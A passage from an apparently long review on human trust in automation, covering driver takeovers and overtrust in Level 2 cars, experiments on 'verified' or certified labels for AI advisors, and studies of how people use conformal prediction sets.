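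The two-stage request is easy to add and seems to solve that problem, at least in a simulator. But looking at the road is only the first part of situation awareness. A driver may see a lorry ahead without realising that it is braking, and a gaze camera would not detect this. Researchers could test for it by asking a SAGAT question just after the handover, such as "What will the lorry do next?"

Liang and colleagues note that drivers take about the same time to get their hands or feet ready in different situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex, but that the time until they make a deliberate input varies. A manufacturer that measured only how quickly drivers touch the wheel would therefore miss most of the effect of a difficult situation.

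### Supervised driving on real roads

Drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without any request from the car, which experiments that prompt them with alarms cannot capture. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. It excludes planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes, leaving 6,206. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

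In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou compared the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in the 5 seconds before and the 5 seconds after that moment. It was shorter afterwards in 78.5% of cases. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. A driver who has formally taken over may therefore need about another second to stop the situation from getting worse.

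This doesn't mean the drivers made things worse. People step in when a gap is closing, and braking takes time to reverse that. Drivers also tended to take over when the car was closing in faster than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests many were supervising well. But the data include only drivers who did take over, so they can't show how often people failed to. The drivers had also installed openpilot, an open-source system, in their own cars, either to drive or to record the factory system, so they are probably more interested in the technology than most owners.

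Some automated cars give drivers almost no warning that they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. The cars requested a takeover about half a second before leaving the lane, but an average driver needs more than five times as long to take over. The request comes too late to be much use, so drivers have to notice the drift themselves.

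### What owners believe and how attention fades

Many drivers are comfortable treating cars they must supervise as fully self-driving. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable doing this, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems require constant supervision, so this is overtrust as Lee and See define it. The survey can't show whether the systems caused the differences or attracted different buyers.

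Attention also declines with use. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month, and ten of them had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls the speed. By the end of the month, these ten drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the increase fits Bainbridge's argument that people cannot keep watching a system that rarely needs them. The decline in attention also means that a test on a driver's first day will overstate how well drivers supervise the car.

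### Crashes and recalls

In a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane towards a concrete barrier and sped up. The NTSB found that the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the 6 seconds before the crash, and he neither braked nor steered.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later found the same pattern in a larger set of crashes. In a review of Autopilot closed in April 2024, it identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds before impact. The average driver in a takeover experiment would have had time to act, so these drivers were probably not watching the road. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention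 were too weak for the freedom it allowed them.

Newer investigations concern Tesla's more capable system. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that NHTSA has stepped up an inquiry covering 3.2 million Teslas, which could lead to a recall. The inquiry began with crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. A separate investigation covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws. Over the past decade, NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations into crashes that may have involved Tesla's driver assistance, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal.

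In one of the 46, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 at over 70 mph and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found in its preliminary report that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Drivers' accounts are therefore poor evidence of who was in control, and investigators need the car's records before they blame the automation.

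The public often can't see those records. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in US filings in November, but the federal records are redacted. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla also redacted the reasons for these crashes, but they still show that stopping is not always safe. UN Regulation 157 addresses this for Level 3 cars by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

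None of these counts gives a crash rate, because they don't include the distance people drove without crashing. They also can't show whether the same drivers would have crashed more often without assistance.

### Do driver monitoring and stricter limits help?

Manufacturers can reply that misuse is a design problem with known remedies. A car can track the driver's eyes, escalate its warnings, and prevent the automation from engaging on roads it was not designed for. The NTSB has called for such road limits since 2017.

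Some evidence suggests that monitoring changes drivers' behaviour. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot over about a month and set off 3,858 attention warnings. They responded within about 3 seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which shows only that a hand is on the wheel. IIHS concluded that the reminders were very effective at changing what drivers did, and that better safeguards were needed to make drivers more attentive.

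Tesla's recall of December 2023 tested stronger warnings on a much larger scale, though without a control group. The company updated the software of about two million US cars to add alerts and checks on the driver. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse that part. A few crashes after an update don't prove that it failed, but letting drivers turn off a safeguard makes it least effective for those who most need it.

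Ford's BlueCruise tracks the driver's gaze with cameras, which are harder to satisfy than sensors in the steering wheel. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that the system passed that distance in 2026. The figure shows how widely people use BlueCruise but doesn't measure how many crashes the cameras prevented. NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise in 2024, after two fatal crashes in which Fords hit stationary cars at night. To measure the cameras' effect, researchers would need to compare similar drivers with and without gaze monitoring over several months, and count long glances away from the road as well as crashes.

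Limits on where a system works have a stronger logical case, because they don't depend on the driver's attention. If the system cannot engage on a street with pedestrians, it will not hit one there while the driver supervising it is looking at a phone. These limits make the system available less often, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to prefer wide availability.

New international rules do little for cars that a driver must supervise. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which set common safety requirements and a shared validation method (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027 and require audited safety management and continuous monitoring (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). But CTV News notes that they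 do not cover assisted systems, where drivers' inattention has been the main problem. China plans stricter national standards for Levels 3 and 4, with more user training and information to prevent misuse (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026).

Some companies are removing the driver instead. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over in the usual way, and the safety argument does not include a takeover time. The automation must handle every situation that it would otherwise have handed to a driver. NHTSA opened an inquiry the day service began (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026) into the data Tesla had used to certify the car, including its decisions that certain federal safety standards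 did not apply.

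## Does telling users that a system is verified change their trust?

In an experiment with 520 people, describing a robo-advisor (software that invests people's money) as mathematically verified did not raise their trust in it, although they felt they understood it better. Other labels have raised trust, most clearly when people rated the same system with and without the label. But a label improves safety only if people come to rely more on good systems than on bad ones, and most label studies can't show whether that happens.

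### Why a proof might work as a signal

Most users can't check a proof, so they have to judge a system by other evidence. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which people infer from cues such as an accuracy figure or a seal. A cue can make their perception more accurate only if it is relevant and available, and people notice and use it. A proof is highly relevant, but users may overlook a mention of it or not know what it means.

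Signalling theory, from economics, explains how a proof could still help people who don't understand it. A developer knows more about the system than its users do, and can reveal some of that knowledge by doing something that the developer of a bad system would find hard to copy. Suppose there are 1,000 robo-advisors on the market, 800 sound and 200 unsound, and that 480 of the sound ones and 12 of the unsound ones carry a "verified" label. A customer who knows no logic can be 98% sure that a labelled advisor is sound (480 out of 492), compared with 63% for an unlabelled one. If unsound advisors carried the label as often as sound ones, the figure would be 80% with or without it.

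Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formal verification for roboadvisors* that proofs should be especially hard to misuse as signals, because they take so much time and computing power to produce. However, customers see only the word "verified", which a company can print without producing a proof. The label's credibility therefore depends on the credibility of whoever stops companies from using it falsely.

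An earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect trust, but did increase it when people trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood verification seals least and wanted them most, so demand for verification is poor evidence that people know what it covers.

Engineers usually produce proofs for people other than the system's users. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, call evidence that a system meets its specification a "hard assurance". Such evidence is used for certification and often means little to users. They call features designed to influence users' trust and behaviour "soft assurances". Labelling a system "verified" is an attempt to use a hard assurance as a soft one.

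### The robo-advisor experiment

Tausch's team recruited people in Germany through Prolific and asked them to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and wanted to invest some of it through an online bank. The bank assigned each person one of four advisors. Three were versions of an AI called FinBot, and the fourth was a human, Holger Müller.

People in the verified group read, in German, that FinBot "has been mathematically verified" and that its "correct functioning has been formally proven". They also read that this "ensures that the AI reliably delivers the results it is supposed to deliver", and the text included the term "formal guarantees". A caveat followed that "this does not ensure standards and appropriate processes in the work of FinBot".

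The certified group read that TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot. They also read that FinBot therefore "meets the necessary standards for its work", but that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The third group got no information about quality. The description of the human advisor covered his training and an external audit, and included a caveat like the one for the certified FinBot.

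Participants answered the advisor's questions about their finances and preferences, looked at a proposed portfolio and chose how much to invest. They then filled in questionnaires on trust, mistrust and dependability (for example, whether the advisor seemed predictable). They also rated statements about their own understanding, such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works".

| Average result | FinBot, no information | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human |
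|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Mistrust (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.93 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |

The three FinBots did not differ significantly in trust, mistrust or dependability. On a five-point trust scale, the verified FinBot scored 0.12 points lower than the one without any information (95% confidence interval about −0.34 to +0.10). This interval excludes an increase in trust of more than about a tenth of a point from the label.

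This result applies to one particular description, which may have understated the proof in some ways and overstated it in others. Its caveat, which the group that got no information did not see, may have cancelled some of the reassurance. Everyone also saw the same portfolio regardless of the preferences they had given, and it included cryptocurrencies. Cautious people who had read that FinBot reliably did its job may have doubted this when they saw what it proposed.

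"Correct functioning" is also much broader than anything a proof is likely to cover. As an example of what verification could show, Tausch and colleagues give a property whose first part is

∀x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

Here x stands for a client's answers and f(x) for the recommended portfolio. The formula means that every risk-averse client gets a low-risk portfolio, whatever else they answer. It doesn't mean that the portfolio will make money.

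### Did verification change how much people invested?

The paper's title asks whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and its abstract reports a median investment of €65,000 with the verified FinBot, compared with €50,000. The abstract also gives the sum available as "10.000€", which is less than either median. That figure is missing a zero, since people could invest up to €100,000 according to the methods section.

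The average investment did not differ significantly between the three FinBots (p = 0.54). A rank-based comparison, which suits such uneven data better, also found no significant difference (p = 0.42). People invested about €4,300 more with the verified FinBot than with the one without quality information, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly −€3,300 to +€12,000, so verification might have had a worthwhile effect on investment or none at all.

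The difference in medians is less impressive than it looks, because people favoured a few sums such as €50,000 and €80,000. In a group of 129, the median is the 65th answer in order of size. If exactly 65 people invest €50,000 or less and nobody chooses a sum between €50,000 and €65,000, one person switching from €50,000 to €65,000 moves the median by €15,000. The real answers were probably less extreme, but this is why a large gap between medians can mean little. The verified FinBot also had the largest share of people who invested nothing, at 7.5%.

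In Tausch and colleagues' study, the seal did not change how much people said they trusted their advisor. People who trusted their advisor more did invest more, and trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the sums invested. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence behaviour unconsciously, without changing reported trust, but their data show no clear difference in behaviour for this to explain.

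The paper reports one significant difference in investment, between the human and the three FinBots combined. But the test has 255 degrees of freedom, which fits a comparison of two groups with 257 people in total, so it probably compared the human only with the FinBot that had no quality information. The difference between those two was about €8,000.

### Feeling informed and judging by results

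The label's only clear effect was that people felt they understood the advisor better. Self-rated understanding was about half a standard deviation higher for the verified FinBot than for the one without quality information. Tausch and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a clear understanding of a system helps people use it.

But nobody tested whether the picture was accurate. The text about verification said almost nothing about how FinBot chooses investments, so people may have felt better informed without being able to predict what it would do. If so, the label could make them less likely to ask questions. With LeanSide's "verified" mark, by contrast, doubtful students became more confident only after comparing the verified steps with what they had meant.

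At the end of the experiment, participants learned how their investment had done over five years. Half read that it had gained 10% a year, which would turn €100,000 into about €161,000. The others read that it had lost 3% a year, which would leave about €86,000. Participants who read of a gain rated the advisor's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for those who read of a loss. Their trust was also 1.25 standard deviations higher.

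According to the text, the result was partly due to the market, so the result was weak evidence about the advisor. Even a robo-advisor that always respects its clients' risk tolerance will lose money in a bad year, and a reckless one can do well in a good year.

The researchers had also expected a verified advisor to lose more trust after a failure, because people would have expected more of it, but they found no clear sign of this backlash. The human advisor seemed to lose the most trust, though no two advisors differed significantly.

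### Why some labels raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest increase in trust, based on a survey of 302 people in Switzerland. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it, from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label based on an audit of 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated the same AI again with the label.

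| | Without label | With label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. A rise of 9 points out of 100 corresponds to about 0.36 points on FinBot's five-point trust scale, well above the largest increase consistent with the robo-advisor data. The conversion is only rough because the scales differ, but the two results seem to conflict.

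The most likely reason the results differ is how the studies measured trust. Each participant in the robo-advisor experiment saw only one advisor. The Swiss participants rated the same AI twice, so they could see that only the label had changed. Between the two ratings, 71% said they would be more likely to accept the AI's decisions if it had a label. Some may then have raised their second rating to be consistent with that answer. No group rated the AI twice without a label, so the Swiss study can't separate the label's effect from the effect of being asked again.

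Baseline trust is a weaker explanation. Tausch and colleagues cite research on website seals suggesting that a seal raises trust only when trust starts below a certain level. That would fit the larger increase in the Swiss high-stakes cases, where people trusted the AI less to begin with. But trust in the unlabelled FinBot was also moderate, equivalent to about 54 on a scale from 0 to 100. The label didn't raise it, even though it had almost as much room to rise as trust in the Swiss high-stakes cases.

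Stakes could matter too, but their effect can't be separated from that of low initial trust in the Swiss study. Nobody in either study had anything real to lose. People investing their own savings might read a description of a proof more carefully, or they might ignore it and check the advisor's returns from last year.

The labels also covered different things. Data protection and security are familiar concerns, whereas few people know what formal verification is. The verified FinBot's introduction did not name an outside body that had checked the proof. In the Swiss survey, 49% of people wanted the government to award labels, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. But the lack of a named issuer can't be the whole explanation, because naming TÜV did not help the certified FinBot.

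Wording alone seems to matter little. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them about AI that assists drivers. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall acceptance, confidence, intention to use the technology or how much they blamed the AI when something went wrong.

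The two groups differed on only two of the eight individual questions. People in the "trustworthy" group thought that such AI would be easier to learn to use (p = 0.048), but this could easily be chance given the number of tests. They also agreed more that it cares about people's well-being (p = 0.003). The second result is stronger, but they had read in their guidelines that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so they may just have been repeating that. Since both groups got a favourable description, the study can't show how either description compares with none.

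### Do labels help people tell safe systems from unsafe ones?

All these studies compare average trust, which is the wrong measure for safety. Suppose that people decide whether to accept recommendations from equal numbers of sound and unsound systems, with these invented results:

| | Accept sound systems | Accept unsound systems | Average | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 |
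| Label A | 85% | 70% | 77.5% | 0.51 |
| Label B | 85% | 30% | 57.5% | 1.56 |

Label A only makes people more willing to accept any system, sound or unsound, while label B helps them tell the two apart. A study of average trust would suggest that label A works and label B has no effect. A label that leaves average trust unchanged, as FinBot's did, could therefore still be valuable. The robo-advisor experiment could not detect this benefit because its FinBots did not differ in quality, and neither the Swiss survey nor the car study could detect it.

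Researchers can detect a change in trust by having people choose between good and bad systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which people could either make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Some groups could see each system's accuracy score, which was a useful but incomplete guide to its quality.

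The scores worked much like label B. People avoided most of the bad systems and made better decisions, but did not delegate more often overall. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it shrank when bad systems dominated the market, which is when people need the information most.

When people could see both a system's accuracy and the quality of the data behind it, they avoided the bad systems but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. Some of that caution might be welcome in a safety setting.

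An accuracy score is also more informative than a seal, which is either there or not. Several of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted accuracy figures, and some warned that a label without them could lead to "blind trust". A missing seal is ambiguous, because the system may have failed an audit or never had one. Labels with several levels avoid this. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people labels for low, medium and high data security on imaginary products. Trust rose with each level, and people trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with a medium label. Participants clearly understood the labels, but the study did not test whether they would notice a product that fell short of its label.

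*Certified But Imperfect* (2026) comes closer, because it varied both certification and the AI's reliability. The 644 participants used an AI that identified bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study, certification made people more trusting and less vigilant before they used the system. Afterwards, their trust and vigilance depended mainly on how reliable it had been. With unreliable systems, certification made people follow correct advice more often, but this doesn't show whether they rejected wrong advice.

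The effect on vigilance before use is the more worrying result for systems that rarely fail, because users may go years without the experience that would correct it. To separate the influence of what people read about a system from that of what they then see, researchers need to control both. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) controlled both in a study of 418 people in the UK, who had an incentive to perform well and assessed 15 cases with an AI that classifies skin lesions.

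Users may assume that a "verified" label covers situations or properties that the proof doesn't, so studies of formal guarantees also need to compare users' trust within the proof's scope with their trust outside it. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of a web seal that certified a company's business practices but led customers to expect better products.

A simulator study of the warehouse robot could test this. Some forklift drivers would read that the robot is "verified", some that it is "proved to stop before the zone if its map is up to date", and some would get no label. On a few runs, the researchers would move the tape marking the zone without updating the robot's map. If drivers who saw "verified" checked the robot less often on those runs than drivers without a label, the label would have made the warehouse more dangerous, even though the proof was correct. The longer label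 would be useful if it led drivers to check the map.

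## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage and the people who use them

Unlike a "verified" label, which makes one claim about everything a system does, conformal prediction gives people information about each case. Instead of a single answer from a classifier, they get a set of possible answers, which is usually larger when the classifier is less confident. The method guarantees that, on average, a chosen share of the sets, such as 90%, contain the right answer. It does not guarantee that people will choose correctly from the set. In several experiments, people did better with such sets than without help, but they often picked a wrong answer from a set that contained the right one.

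### How to build a prediction set

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). It works with any existing classifier. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, use the example of a telehealth doctor who judges photos of skin conditions with help from a computer vision model. The common variant, split conformal prediction, would have four steps here:

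1. Set aside some photos with known diagnoses that the model has not trained on. Suppose there are 99.
2. Score each photo by how badly the model did on the true diagnosis. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave it. If the patient had psoriasis and the model gave psoriasis 30%, the score is 0.70.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold. Here n is the number of photos, α is the error rate the clinic will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
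4. For a new photo, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and return all those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.75. Every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 25% then goes into the set:

| Patient | Eczema | Psoriasis | Melanoma | Ringworm | Other | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 4% | 1% | 2% | 1% | Eczema |
| B | 48% | 30% | 12% | 6% | 4% | Eczema, psoriasis |
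| C | 23% | 22% | 18% | 17% | 20% | Empty |

Patient B's set leaves out melanoma, although many doctors would want to follow up a 12% chance of it. The threshold treats all errors as equally serious. Patient C's set is empty because no diagnosis reaches 25%, and an empty set is an awkward way to express uncertainty. Several of the experiments below used a more elaborate score, which adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely answer down and tends to give larger sets for hard cases.

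### Why the threshold works

The guarantee is

P(true answer in set) ≥ 1 − α

and the proof is a matter of ranking. Score the new photo on its true diagnosis and add this to the 99 scores from step 2, which makes 100. If the new photo is the same kind of case as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability 90% it is among the 90 smallest, and then it is at or below the threshold, so the set contains the true diagnosis. Nothing in this argument requires a good model. With a bad one, the sets are just larger.

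Formally, "the same kind of case" means that the 100 cases are exchangeable, so shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. This is weaker than independence, but it can easily fail in a clinic. Patients may start using phones with different cameras, or an outbreak may change which conditions they have. Somebody then has to notice the change and recalibrate.

### What 90% coverage leaves out

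The 90% is an average over both new patients and the possible choices of calibration photos. If many clinics each calibrated with 99 independent photos, about 95% of them would have true coverage between 83% and 95%. With 999 photos, the range would narrow to 88% to 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the usual guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small. The two-layer form that Li and colleagues recommend for statistical guarantees avoids this problem because it includes a separate probability that the calibration data are misleading.

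Coverage can also differ greatly between cases. If 80% of patients have easy conditions with 98% coverage and the other 20% have hard ones with 58%, the average is still 90%. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. Guarantees for groups specified in advance are possible, but they need more data. Even specialists describe the coverage guarantee loosely. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says a 95% set containing diseases B and D means that the disease is "either B or D with 95% probability". Hullman and colleagues call it a mistake to apply the guarantee to a particular set, and compare it to a common misreading of confidence intervals.

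A clinic's procedures can concentrate the errors too. Suppose doctors treat immediately when the set has only one diagnosis and order tests otherwise. Of 1,000 patients, 400 get one-diagnosis sets, and 60 of those sets are wrong. Of the other 600 sets, 40 omit the true diagnosis. Overall coverage is 90%, but 15% of the patients treated immediately get treatment for the wrong condition. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, a Harvard project on medical AI, therefore calls for a separate limit on errors among the patients whom clinicians act on.

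### From a covering set to a right answer

Even if the set contains the true diagnosis, the doctor still has to find it. When people must choose from the set, their accuracy is

P(set contains the answer) × P(right choice, given that it does)

If prediction sets contain the correct answer 90% of the time, and users pick it from 85% of the sets that contain it, their overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. Raising coverage doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, because it makes the sets larger, and the correct answer can be harder to pick from a larger set. If coverage rises to 95% but users pick correctly from only 78% of the sets that contain the answer, accuracy drops to 74.1%.

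*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) shows the range of outcomes with two simulated users. An "expert verifier" always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, so their accuracy equals the coverage. A guesser picks an answer from the set at random. If the sets always had three answers and 90% coverage, the verifier would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%.

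Real users fall in between, and it isn't obvious what they should do with a set. A calibrated probability lets a doctor weigh the chance of melanoma against the harm of missing it, but a set doesn't show which of its members is most likely. Hullman and colleagues cite a result that prediction sets are optimal for people who want the best outcome in the worst case, but point out that this strategy may not suit every use. A doctor who followed it might refer every patient whose set includes melanoma to a specialist.

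### Sets compared with lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a company or a sports team. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the sets to contain the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists did, so any advantage over the lists had to come from the sets' smaller average size or from what participants could infer from how the size varied.

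| Task | Model's first answer right | Average set size | Stated coverage | People chose from the set | Advantage over lists, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 1.7 | 94% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67% | 2.5 | 92% | 92% | 0.4 |
| Names | 91% | 1.8 | 98% | 99% | 0.7 |

People were significantly more accurate with sets than with lists on all three tasks. They also chose from the sets about as often as the sets were supposed to contain the right answer. Their reliance looks well calibrated overall, but they may not have chosen outside the set in the cases where it lacked the right answer.

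On the emotions task, people with sets got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people with lists. The sets contained the right answer about 92% of the time, so people picked it at most 64% of the time when it was there. On both this task and the names task, they would have done better by always accepting the model's first answer. But the researchers had deliberately withheld the order, so participants couldn't see which answer the model ranked first. Showing the order might have closed some of that gap, or it might have made people accept the first answer without thinking.

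The researchers also repeated the emotions task with new participants and slightly larger sets, averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, at the same coverage target. Accuracy was 56.9%, which is consistent with larger sets helping less. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +6 percentage points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Within the experiment, people were most accurate when the set had one answer, partly because those cases were also easier for people without help.

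Prediction sets did not consistently save time. People classified names faster with them, but on the emotions task the group without help was fastest.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

The sets in that experiment stayed short because there were only 10 or 20 possible answers. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) describes a task with 1,000 possible labels, where some sets contained dozens. The researchers analysed responses from 599 people, who each labelled 16 images. Four images resembled the calibration data. The other 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost added digitally, which broke exchangeability. Participants saw either no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. They could always search for labels that weren't displayed.

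For familiar images that were hard for the model, short sets worked best. With sets averaging 8 labels, people got 74% right, compared with 65% when they saw the top ten labels and 56% when they saw only the top one, though the uncertainty intervals overlapped. With sets averaging 52 labels, accuracy was only 53%. On easy images, sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse.

The results for hard unfamiliar images were more complicated:

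| Hard unfamiliar images | No predictions | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets averaging 30 labels: display contained the right label | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Sets averaging 30 labels: people were right | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Sets averaging 91 labels: display contained the right label | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Sets averaging 91 labels: people were right | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

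Prediction sets beat both other displays on these images, but in the second group they were no better than showing nothing. People got 52% right there without the top-ten list and did worse with it, probably because they trusted it too much.

The sets did well partly because they still contained the right label for 90% of the chosen images, although the theory no longer guaranteed this. The model's confidence was lower on blurred photos, so its sets grew. A different change might leave a model's confidence high when its predictions are wrong, and the sets would then be small and misleading. Zhang and colleagues say that future studies should test what happens when coverage fails.

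They attribute the trouble with long sets to the mental effort of checking many wrong labels. This is plausible, but they measured accuracy and what people would pay for each display, not workload. People took slightly longer with sets and top-ten lists than with the other displays. When people with sets answered wrongly on familiar images, the set contained the right answer about 60% of the time. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites another study in which large sets could confuse people or slow them down. Giving people a NASA-TLX questionnaire after blocks of short and long sets would be an inexpensive test of the explanation.

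People did not recognise how useful the sets were. They offered an average of $1.78 for access to sets in another round, slightly less than the $1.84 they offered for the top ten, although sets had raised their earnings the most. For every display, they offered far more than the roughly $0.90 to $1 they had earned from it.

### What doctors did with sets

Most participants in these studies were members of the public, so a trial with specialists is valuable. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked 62 cardiologists to read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis and the other received a set of possible diagnoses. Sets significantly improved accuracy, with an effect of 0.53 standard deviations on complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than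 ten years of experience. Adding an explanation specific to the case also helped.

This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which researchers simulate the system's behaviour. It shows that the format can help doctors, but not how they would cope with the sets that a working conformal predictor produces. A set can also contain the right diagnosis more often than a single suggestion, so doctors may have benefited from the extra options rather than the information about uncertainty. Cresswell's team separated these two effects by comparing sets with lists of equal coverage, and a medical trial could do the same.

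*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the prediction sets from three conformal methods with the sets of labels several experts gave the same images of cervical cells. The methods reliably covered the true class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely. A doctor who trusts the coverage figure might spend time ruling these out or order an unnecessary test.

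Doctors also care more about some errors than others, and guarantees against the worst ones need a lot of data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested whether three medical imaging datasets could support a limit on the rate of severe errors. Two supported an overall limit of 5%, and none supported a limit of 1%. As with rare pilot errors, ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 relevant cases without an error, and claims about several groups of patients at once take more.

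### Should people be able to overrule the set?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* that people should have to choose from the prediction set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants, who sorted distorted photos into 16 categories such as dog, boat and oven. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them pick any category. If the set was empty, both versions offered all 16 categories.

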